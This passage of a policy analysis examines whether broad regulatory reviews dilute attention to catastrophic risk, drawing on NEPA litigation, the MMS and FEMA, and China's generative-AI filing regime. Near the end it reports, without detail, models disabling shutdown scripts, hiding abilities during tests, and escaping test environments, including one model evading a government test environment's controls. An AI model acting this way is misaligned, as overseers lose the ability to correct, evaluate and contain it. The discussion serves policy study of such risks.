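A broad review at Los Alamos had prompted workers to thin trees in time, but in Mendocino a dispute over owls delayed the same kind of work. The fire there probably harmed the owls more than thinning would have. This is evidence that a secondary topic can delay protection against a much larger danger. But the court order had ended more than two years before the fire, so the lawsuit doesn't explain all of the lost time. The plaintiffs also relied on the Endangered Species Act, which would have protected the owl even if NEPA didn't cover wildlife. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

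### Delay in court and delay from fear of court

Lawsuits can delay a project directly, while a case runs, or indirectly, when agencies write longer studies because they fear being sued. Most of the datasets measure only the direct delay.

If opponents sue over 28% of large projects and each suit lasts 19 months, lawsuits take up an average of roughly five months per large project. Projects lose less time than this if construction continues during the case. Between 2001 and 2013, plaintiffs obtained a temporary halt in 128 suits, about one for every twelve filed. Projects can lose more time if lenders refuse to release money until the case is over.

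The indirect delay could be much larger, but it is harder to observe. The best evidence is that agencies spent four times as long studying new highways as solar farms, and opponents sued over the highways less than half as often. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of this difference to who pays for the wait. A solar developer has private money at stake and may prefer to finish the study quickly and accept the risk of a lawsuit. A state highway department has public money and less reason to hurry, so it can keep revising its study to make it "litigation proof".

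Ruple and Race saw a similar pattern across agencies. The Forest Service finished its statements faster than average and faced more suits than its share of statements would predict, while the Federal Highway Administration was slow and faced few. They took this as a warning that strict deadlines could lead to more suits. With so few agencies, the pattern could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Highways also differ from forests in many ways; for example, a highway takes years to design whether or not anyone threatens to sue.

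Surveys give more direct evidence of staff motives. In a 2011 study of Forest Service staff, team leaders said they chose between a short assessment and a full statement based more on the risk of controversy and litigation than on a project's likely effects. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) describes that survey and another in which planners said they made projects less ambitious to prevent lawsuits.

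Fear of lawsuits can also make a project more expensive instead of slower. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which moved a city motorway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset its effects, partly to keep opponents from suing. Those agreements accounted for half of the project's total cost. A project that avoided all lawsuits through such agreements would not appear in a count of lawsuits.

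### How an added topic changes the chance of a suit

A wider scope gives opponents more grounds to sue. Suppose, for illustration, that each topic in a review has a 3% chance of drawing a lawsuit, independently of the others. With three topics, the chance of no suit is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, so the chance of at least one is about 9%. With 12 topics, the chance of at least one rises to about 31%. For *n* topics that each have a chance *p* of drawing a suit, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

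Treating the risk of a lawsuit over each topic as independent probably overstates the effect. People sue mainly because they dislike a project, and then look for a flaw in the study. A group that opposes a dam will usually file one suit with five complaints rather than five suits, and if it can't complain about fish, it may complain about traffic instead.

A second model allows for this by assuming that only 10% of projects have an opponent with the money and determination to sue. For those projects, each topic has a 30% chance of containing a flaw the opponent can use. A review with one topic still has a 3% chance of drawing a suit (30% of 10%). Adding topics raises that chance, but never above 10%. Suppose also that each usable complaint has a 20% chance of winning.

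| Topics in the review | Chance of a suit if topics are independent | Chance of a suit with one determined opponent | Chance that the agency loses to that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 9% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 31% | 9.9% | 5.2% |

Going from three topics to 12 now raises the chance of a suit by only half but triples the chance that the agency loses. An agency that wants to avoid losing would still have good reason to write a longer study. This may be why documents kept growing while the number of suits fell.

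The kind of topic matters as well as the number. A second wildlife chapter mostly gives the same conservation group another complaint, while a chapter on noise could give neighbours a case they didn't have before, which would bring the result closer to the independent model.

In 1994 President Clinton told agencies to address how their actions affect poor and minority communities, a goal known as environmental justice, and NEPA studies began to cover it. It is a clear example of an added goal, yet it appeared in fewer than 6% of the rulings in Breakthrough's larger sample. The common complaints in NEPA cases from 2001 to 2015, according to research that Bennon and Wilson summarise, concerned the number of alternatives, cumulative effects, measures to reduce harm and the scope of the analysis. An agency can finish a chapter on a defined subject, but these duties are open-ended because a plaintiff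 can nearly always name one more alternative or nearby project. The court records therefore give more reason to worry about vague duties than about a long list of specific ones, although they don't show how much staff time the environmental justice chapters took.

### California's law

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) follows NEPA's model but goes further. It requires agencies to reduce significant environmental harm where feasible, while NEPA only requires them to study it. CEQA also sets a low threshold for a full report. An agency must write one if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that a project may cause significant harm, even if other evidence points the other way.

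The law's largest expansion came from a court. In 1972 opponents of a planned development of condominiums and shops in Mammoth Lakes, a ski town, argued that the county should have studied its environmental effects before issuing a permit. The county's side answered that the law applied only to public works. The California Supreme Court ruled that September that it also covered private projects that need a government permit, and the legislature added the rule to the statute by the end of the year. The ruling widened the law's coverage without changing its scope. Agencies had to consider the same effects as before but in far more projects, which made the broad scope much more expensive. An ordinary block of flats on private land seldom needs federal approval, so NEPA rarely applies to it, but it does need a permit from a city or county.

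The best-known example is the dispute over student noise in Berkeley. The University of California planned to house about 1,100 students and some formerly homeless people at People's Park, near its campus. Neighbourhood groups sued, and in February 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the university should have studied the noise that students might make at parties in the surrounding streets. The ruling had a basis in the statute, which lists noise as part of the environment, but probably few of the people who voted for the law in 1970 expected it to cover student parties.

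The legislature responded within months, passing a law that September under which noise from a housing project's residents or their guests is not an environmental effect. The California Supreme Court applied the new law in June 2024 and ruled for the university. The noise question helped delay the project, but it was not the only cause. The appeals court had also faulted the university for not considering other sites, so the plaintiffs would have had a case without the noise claim, and protesters had stopped construction in August 2022.

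California made much larger cuts in June 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills alongside the state budget. One exempts most housing in built-up areas from CEQA if it follows local planning rules and meets other conditions, including a 20-acre limit for most sites. The other exempts several other kinds of project, including day-care centres, food banks and advanced manufacturing factories on industrial land. Environmental groups objected strongly to the factory exemption because factories can pollute nearby neighbourhoods.

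The second bill also limits review more selectively. If a housing project misses an exemption because it fails a single condition, the review need only cover the effects of that failure. For example, a project that would qualify if its site were not sensitive no longer needs chapters on traffic and views. The review still addresses the condition the project failed, but it omits most of the material that opponents could use to delay the project for other reasons.

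### Staffing, coordination and breadth

Forest Service records give the most detailed view of ordinary reviews. Fleischman and colleagues obtained data from the agency's internal tracking system on 33,976 decisions between 2005 and 2018. The median review took 131 days, and only 1.9% of decisions needed a full environmental impact statement. Some local units finished their projects in half the time others took, although all worked under the same law and had to consider the same range of effects.

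The number of new projects had also fallen to less than half its level before 2010. Fleischman and colleagues linked this to flat or falling budgets, the retirement of experienced staff and worsening fires that drew people away from other work. The decline continued under three presidents without any clear connection to changes in NEPA policy. In *Response to the journal of forestry article*, Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021) agreed that the number of reviews had fallen but found that the budgets supporting them had been flat or rising. This dispute is about how many projects the agency started, not how long each review took. According to Bennon and Wilson, a later study of 41,000 Forest Service decisions found that staff turnover and inadequate budgets delayed reviews, and named a culture of "litigation aversion" as another possible source of delay.

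Coordination matters most for large projects, which often involve several agencies. An energy project that crosses a wetland may involve the Interior Department, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Energy Department. Earlier research by the Clean Air Task Force, which published *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that permitting for transmission lines took longer because of weak support for coordination and too little agency capacity.

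Agencies can also save time with "tiered" reviews, in which they first study the general effects of, say, solar farms across a desert region, then rely on that work when they study individual sites. For low-carbon energy, Zapatka and Landau found a median of 593 days for a tiered statement and 1,087 for a standard one. The samples were small and the figures leave out the time spent on the regional study, but they suggest that much of the time that breadth adds comes from repeating the same analysis for every project.

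Some delay has little to do with the review. All of the 355 large projects had received their final statements by 2018, but by autumn 2022 fewer than half were operating and 14% had been cancelled. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the time it takes to develop a renewable project falls outside the formal NEPA process. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. That is plausible for projects in general, but much less certain for a new highway that spends nearly ten years under study.

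No dataset makes it possible to calculate each cause's share of the delay. The faster statements since 2019 and the twofold differences between Forest Service units both suggest that breadth alone doesn't explain why some reviews take much longer than others. But they don't rule out that breadth adds a similar amount of time to every full statement, because no comparable group of American projects went through a narrow review. For the great majority of decisions, which get a short review and face no lawsuit, staffing and local management probably matter more than scope. For the largest projects, fear of a lawsuit probably causes more delay than the lawsuits themselves, and a broad scope adds to that fear because it gives an agency more ways to lose in court.

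## Agencies given several missions: offshore drilling and disaster relief

An agency with several jobs can neglect one of them even if nobody sues it. Economists have a theory of when this happens, and it is the strongest support for the dilution argument. Critics of combined missions often point to two American agencies. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of a new department, created mainly to fight terrorism, two years before Hurricane Katrina.

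### Why effort moves to measurable tasks

Some schools base part of teachers' pay on their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drill whatever the test covers and stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that shows when the critics are right.

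In a simplified version, an employee divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and finds an hour equally tiring on either. The employer can't watch the work but can measure some of the results, and pays a bonus at rate *a*₁ for the first task and *a*₂ for the second. The employee's gain is

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *C* is the cost of the total effort. The employee therefore spends each hour on the task with the higher rate. If nobody can measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for the first draws all the effort away from it.

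Imprecise measurement has a similar effect. A bonus based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate a cautious employee for that risk. For a single bonus at rate *a*, the compensation is ½*ra*²σ², where *r* is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The best bonus rate is therefore lower when the measure is noisier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be better than any bonus when important work is hard to measure. They also found that an employer who can divide the work should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another.

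*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the theory to government, with Congress as the employer. Congress rewards or punishes agencies through budgets, powers and unpleasant hearings. Biber expects an agency to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency is honest and wants what Congress wants.

Biber's main example is the Forest Service. In 1960 and 1976 Congress told it to protect wildlife and scenery as well as produce timber. The agency kept increasing timber production through the 1980s and was slow to gather information about the spotted owl. It could easily count the timber it sold, but owls are hard to find. Better measurement would have helped, but Biber thinks agencies often resist it because they have recruited and trained their staff for an older mission.

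### Catastrophe prevention as a goal

Success at preventing catastrophes is very hard to measure. If a careful regulator allows a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one allows 2%, their chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are 90% and 82%. Congress therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of regulator it has from ten years without a disaster. It could count inspections instead, but that would reward regulators for inspecting quickly.

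An AI testing office is in a somewhat better position, because it can score how much a model helps with a pathogen without waiting for an attack. But the score doesn't show whether the review prevented anything.

The theory also doesn't predict that every added goal would displace catastrophe prevention. An office that also had to assess a model's effect on jobs might well neglect jobs instead, because that effect is even harder to measure than success at preventing catastrophes. Goals with countable results, such as refusals to help with fraud, are a greater threat because an office could report progress on them every month. Even these goals would displace catastrophe prevention only if they competed with it, and some work serves several goals at once. For example, a tester who finds a new way past a model's safeguards may help colleagues who work on child safety as well as those who work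 on weapons.

### The Minerals Management Service before 2010

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. It leased seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their rigs, and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas on federal land and offshore. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased by BP, killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. Within about a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to divide the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reported this reasoning and a challenge to it from the policy scholar Christopher Carrigan.

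There was plenty of evidence that the agency had been lax. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device for stopping blowouts might not work in deep water. The MMS required no changes. Government investigators also found that staff in a Louisiana inspection office had accepted meals and hunting trips from the companies they regulated. Many people concluded that the industry had captured the agency, meaning that the agency regulated for the companies' benefit, and that its role in raising revenue had made capture easier.

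In *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017, Carrigan (2012) doubts that revenue collection was to blame. The revenue staff worked mostly near Denver and the offshore staff mostly along the Gulf coast. The two groups cooperated so badly that the offshore staff failed to pass on corrected production figures, which made it harder to check what companies owed. Auditors and Congress criticised the MMS's revenue work for 25 years, while its offshore division won awards. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the agency had sacrificed safety to revenue.

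Carrigan puts more weight on politics. In 1995 Congress reduced the payments due on deep-water oil to encourage drilling, and in 2006 it ordered the MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Polls also showed public opinion shifting towards energy production. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure and might also have given in.

This is a good argument against the simplest explanation, that inspectors went easy on rigs to bring in more money. But Carrigan's figures are consistent with dilution in Congress, which set the agency's priorities. Between 1983 and 1997, the budget for regulating offshore operations fell by 24% after inflation, while the revenue division's staff grew from 466 to 691. Revenue failures could be measured in dollars, so they led to hearings, and Congress then gave the division more money to fix them. From 1998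 to 2009, MMS officials testified at 16 hearings about revenue, not counting budget hearings, and at none about regulating offshore operations. Congress focused on the job that was easier to measure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

The regulatory budget rose by 28% between 1997 and 2009, so the agency was gaining money for safety in the years before the spill. The budgets therefore don't prove that it took money from one job to fund the other.

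### Regulators with one purpose and with several

Carrigan also compared 144 federal agencies, because one agency isn't enough to tell whether combined missions usually cause trouble. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan combined the results for 1,062 programmes into a score out of 100 for each agency.

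| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about nine points lower than the rest. The gap remained after Carrigan controlled for budget and either political leaning or department. Staff in the combined agencies were also slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap.

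The combined agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. If they had routinely neglected regulation in favour of their other work, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower. Both kinds of work seem to have suffered, perhaps because they were hard to coordinate. Or politicians may give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult. A score for meeting goals also might not reflect a growing risk of disaster.

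Carrigan's study has limited relevance to AI review because its combined agencies regulate and also do something else, such as giving grants or running services. An AI office that tested for child safety as well as bioweapons would still only be regulating. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, but largely because those programmes required conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. This is a stronger reason to keep an office from promoting the AI industry while testing its models than to limit the number of harms it tests for. CAISI already has some of this tension, since it is also the industry's main point of contact in government.

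### What splitting the agency achieved

The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took another year because the staff worked so closely together. From October 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

The split gave safety its own director and budget, so the official in charge of safety no longer had to sell leases as well. It is much less clear that the split made drilling safer. Important new rules on well design and companies' safety management came out in October 2010, before the split, when one bureau still handled both leasing and safety. The GAO concluded in 2016 that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight.

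Separation had been tried before. Until 1982 one agency sold offshore leases and another supervised them, and a congressional committee blamed this arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Watt combined the work partly to end such problems.

In July 2026 the department put leasing and safety back in one agency. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had signed an order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. According to JPT, an oil industry journal, the department wants better coordination and says all existing safety standards will remain. Rep. Huffman's office, in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers warned of "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus'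 staff by 20%, which would make it hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts had caused any decline in safety.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

FEMA had about 2,500 permanent staff when it joined the Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. Congress had created the department in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, combining 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees in total.

Funding for emergency preparation reflected the new priority. The GAO found in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the department's grants for first responders that year were for programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Of the department's 15 planning scenarios, 12 were attacks and one was a hurricane. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said the merger had cut FEMA's operating budget by nearly 15%, but department officials disputed this and pointed to growth in its core programmes.

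FEMA was also short of staff. Senate investigators later found that more than 15% of its posts had been vacant before Katrina. In July 2004, FEMA ran an exercise simulating a major hurricane hitting New Orleans, but it postponed a follow-up session because it lacked money for travel.

Katrina reached the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and killed about 1,400 people. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and buses to New Orleans, where thousands of people were stranded. The merger is a plausible cause, but there are several others:

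- **Earlier cuts.** The Bush administration ended a programme that helped communities prepare for disasters in 2001, before the new department existed. In early 2003 Congress halved the main grants for reducing future damage, from 15% of federal disaster aid to 7.5%.
- **Leadership.** Brown and several other senior officials had little experience of emergency management before they came to FEMA.
- **Failures elsewhere.** The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation less than a day before the storm arrived. Floodwalls built by the Army Corps of Engineers then collapsed at water levels they should have withstood.

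FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. But at the time it was spending heavily on secret plans for the government to survive a nuclear war, so that failure may also be an example of dilution. The shift in focus to terrorism probably weakened FEMA's preparation for Katrina, but even a better-prepared FEMA would have faced a flooded city and an incomplete evacuation.

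The measurement theory explains little of this, because a terrorist attack is about as rare as a catastrophic hurricane and successful prevention is just as hard to see. Work on terrorism gained money because political leaders cared about it most after 2001. An AI review that covered only catastrophes could have the same problem. For example, after a major AI-assisted cyberattack, an office might move its best people to cyber tests and neglect pathogens, even though nobody had widened the review's scope.

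### When combined missions help

The Coast Guard joined the Department of Homeland Security on the same day as FEMA. It rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina, and its response was widely praised. It also polices fisheries, intercepts drugs and guards ports, and it can use many of the same boats, helicopters and crews for all these missions. The law that created the department protected the Coast Guard's existing missions from significant cuts. FEMA got comparable protection only in 2006, when Congress kept it in the department but gave back its preparedness work and required its head to have relevant experience. FEMA responded much better to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 than it had to Katrina.

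Preparation for attacks and for natural disasters can overlap in the same way. The GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, such as medical care and communications, were useful for both. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to argue more generally that competing missions harm an agency's performance, but that one agency can still do better than two if the tasks require coordination.

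An agency can also neglect its secondary mission instead of its original one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators were responsible for protecting consumers in addition to their core work. Carrigan recounts in the book that Congress created a separate Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after concluding that these regulators had ignored consumers to focus on their core roles. If the same thing happened in AI review, adding child safety to the duties of an office of weapons specialists would do little harm to the weapons tests, but it would also do little for children and would give parents the impression that the government had checked the models for risks to them.

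### Thirty evaluators and ten risks

The simplest form of dilution is a shortage of time. Suppose an office has 30 evaluators who work every day of a 30-day model review, for a total of 900 person-days. Divided equally, that is 300 person-days for each of three risks, or 90 for each of ten.

Suppose also that a sound test takes 200 days. Three sound tests use 600 of the office's 900 days, which leaves enough for a fourth. If the office split its time evenly among five risks, each test would get 180 days and none would be sound. Ten sound tests would need 2,000 days, or about 67 evaluators. The office could still give its first three tests 200 days each, but the other seven would then get about 43 days each, too few for their results to mean much.

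| Risks | Days per risk with 30 evaluators | Evaluators needed for sound tests | Director's hours per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 225 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 | 180 | 34 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 67 | 6 |

If the legislature pays for 37 more evaluators from a separate budget, the office can test all ten risks properly, and nobody can take money from the pathogen tests to pay for the new ones. But the legislature also has to find enough qualified people, which may be harder than finding the money.

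Separate funding doesn't give the director more time. The last column of the table assumes the director can spend 60 hours on each review, which is 20 hours per risk if there are three risks and 6 hours per risk if there are ten. More risks also produce more hard decisions. If each test has a 20% chance of an ambiguous result that the director must settle, three tests produce an average of 0.6 such results per review and ten produce two. With ten tests, an ambiguous pathogen result is more likely to reach the director in the same week as a dispute about something else.

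Giving the added risks a separate director, as the 2011 split did for offshore safety, would help. But if the government wants a single decision about releasing the model, someone still has to weigh all ten results together within the 30 days.

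## China's filing system: a broad pre-release review in force

China already requires a company to test its model for 31 listed risks, from incitement of separatism to age discrimination, and to satisfy regulators with the results before it offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public.

The legal basis for the filing system is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the Chinese internet, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

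### Which services must file

The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A draft from April 2023 would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment. The final version limits this requirement to providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023).

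This phrase could cover a lot or very little. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that regulators read it broadly. It generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and possibly some products meant only for businesses.

The duty also depends on where the model comes from. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, explains who must file and who only has to register. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* describes what falls outside the system.

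| What the company does | What it owes the regulators |
|---|---|
| Offers the public a model that it built, fine-tuned or hosts itself | A full filing, which the national CAC must accept |
| Offers the public an app that calls a model already on file | A simpler registration with the local office |
| Uses a model only inside the company | No filing |
| Does research that it does not release to the public | No filing |
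| Serves only users abroad | No filing |

### From registration to testing

The filing grew out of a much lighter duty. Since March 2022, platforms that recommend content have had to register their algorithms within ten working days of launch. The 2023 measures refer back to those rules, so on paper a chatbot faces the same formality. In practice regulators built a second and tougher procedure beside it. Bit Wise describes roughly these steps:

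1. The company registers its algorithm, which is usually easy.
2. It tests its own model and submits a report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. It gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts, so that officials can try the model before release.
4. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
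5. Once the national CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some details, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward the documents. Scholars also disagree about what to call the system. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, describes it as registration. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, thinks regulators turned it into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan. No company formally fails, but one that never satisfies the CAC can't launch.

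Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, fears that American reviews would acquire political conditions in the same way. But the Chinese measures were broad from the start and already required chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". The regulators' power over releases then grew in practice.

### What the test contains

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Some of the companies tested against the 2025 standard helped to draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei.

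The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and illegal content | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
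| Individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company prepares at least 2,000 questions on these risks, 500 more that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions from the first set and 300 from each of the others. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions drawn from the first set. It must also refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

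Other requirements concern training data and the design of the service. A company must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". If a service is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit how long children spend on it. All users must have a convenient way to keep their conversations out of training, for example one that takes no more than four clicks.

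The Chinese review therefore covers child safety, discrimination and privacy, all of which CAISI's national security testing leaves out. It is hard to tell how much harm this prevents, because the CAC publishes the names of cleared services but not their results. Developers also publish little. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers and could match published safety results to only 31. Only nine of those releases had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private.

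The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A request for help with a bomb might count as promotion of terrorism, but the model would answer with its safeguards on, unlike many of the models that CAISI tests. A refusal would therefore not show whether the model could help without safeguards.

The standard's minimums assign 850 of the 2,000 questions to political content and discrimination and 280 to the other three groups. The company can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. Suppose it uses 20 of them for dangerous pathogens. A random draw of 1,000 questions would include about ten of these. If the model answered all ten with usable instructions and everything else perfectly, it would score 99%, well above the 90% pass mark. That mark may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one set of usable instructions for a pathogen could be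 unacceptable.

### How many services have cleared the review

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has cleared services at an increasing rate. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total at the end of 2024 and the number added that year, and the difference is the total at the end of 2023. The latest figures come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

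| Date | Services filed, in total | Apps registered, in total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 38 a month over the next year and a half, and 64 a month from July to October 2026. A review covering a long list of risks has not stopped companies from releasing AI services in China. But the speed could mean that officials look at each service only briefly. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models.

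ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three months for an app that uses a model already on file. All of these waits are much longer than the 30 days the American order of June 2026 allows.

The harm from this delay is uncertain. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, and only about 45% had cleared the filing. However, 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. Bit Wise suggested that the wait might lead companies to sell to businesses instead, or to launch abroad first. There is no public count of companies that gave up.

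Companies also don't wait for a review of every new version. According to ChinaTalk, the registry lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Under the standard, companies are to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the registry seldom records the update. This matters more for catastrophic capabilities than for political content, because a new version may have a dangerous ability that the one on file lacked. With political content, officials stay in contact with companies after launch and can complain about what they see.

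### Catastrophic risks in guidance and in binding rules

TC260 warned in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The 2025 standard, which the government issued seven months later, has no test for such a loss of control.

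Framework 2.0, from September 2025, went further. Sheehan and a co-author at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It proposed, among other remedies, keeping such sensitive material out of training data. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and the co-author thought it might preview future standards.

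TC260 published the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control. It calls for research towards commonly accepted rules on catastrophic risks, which suggests that the committee doesn't think such rules exist yet.

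Chinese models already have some of these abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026. The same month, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the developer Z.ai, had found flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, were public. The filing standard has no test of a model's ability to hack or escape controls.

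Binding law has changed less than the guidance. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A 2026 regulation does impose new duties on AI companion services, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes its restrictions for children. One companion-style service completed its filing that September or October.

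In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are the nearest thing to a rule on catastrophic risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and the dangers listed include "operational loss of control". But the guidelines concern developers' own controls and don't make clearance depend on a test for loss of control. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

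### Whether content goals crowded out catastrophic risk

There is some evidence that content checks have drawn effort away from more dangerous abilities. Companies have to update their test questions every month and their list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week, which takes up staff who could be studying those abilities. The CAC had trouble keeping up even without tests for catastrophe. TC260's new working group on AI safety also still seems to be concerned with content. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the AI scientist Zhou Bowen called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the six priorities that the committee published days later. They include companion services, personal data and the safety of agents, but not weapons.

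Still, this is not quite dilution, because preventing catastrophes was never the purpose of this review. Since 2023, whether a service must file has depended on its influence on public opinion, a test whose wording comes from the rules for recommendation algorithms. The CAC, whose main business was online content, built a review of online content. Like Biber's Forest Service, it was shaped more by an older mission than by having too many goals.

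The omission also seems to reflect officials' priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Officials who agreed would probably have left it out even if the test had been much shorter. That view may be changing. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant the same thing as AI safety researchers do.

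If the priority does change, China can build on its filing system. The CAC can already demand access to a model before release and hold it back, while CAISI relies on agreements with developers. Bit Wise suggested that a licensing system of this kind could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. China also has people who can run the tests. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI monitors models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

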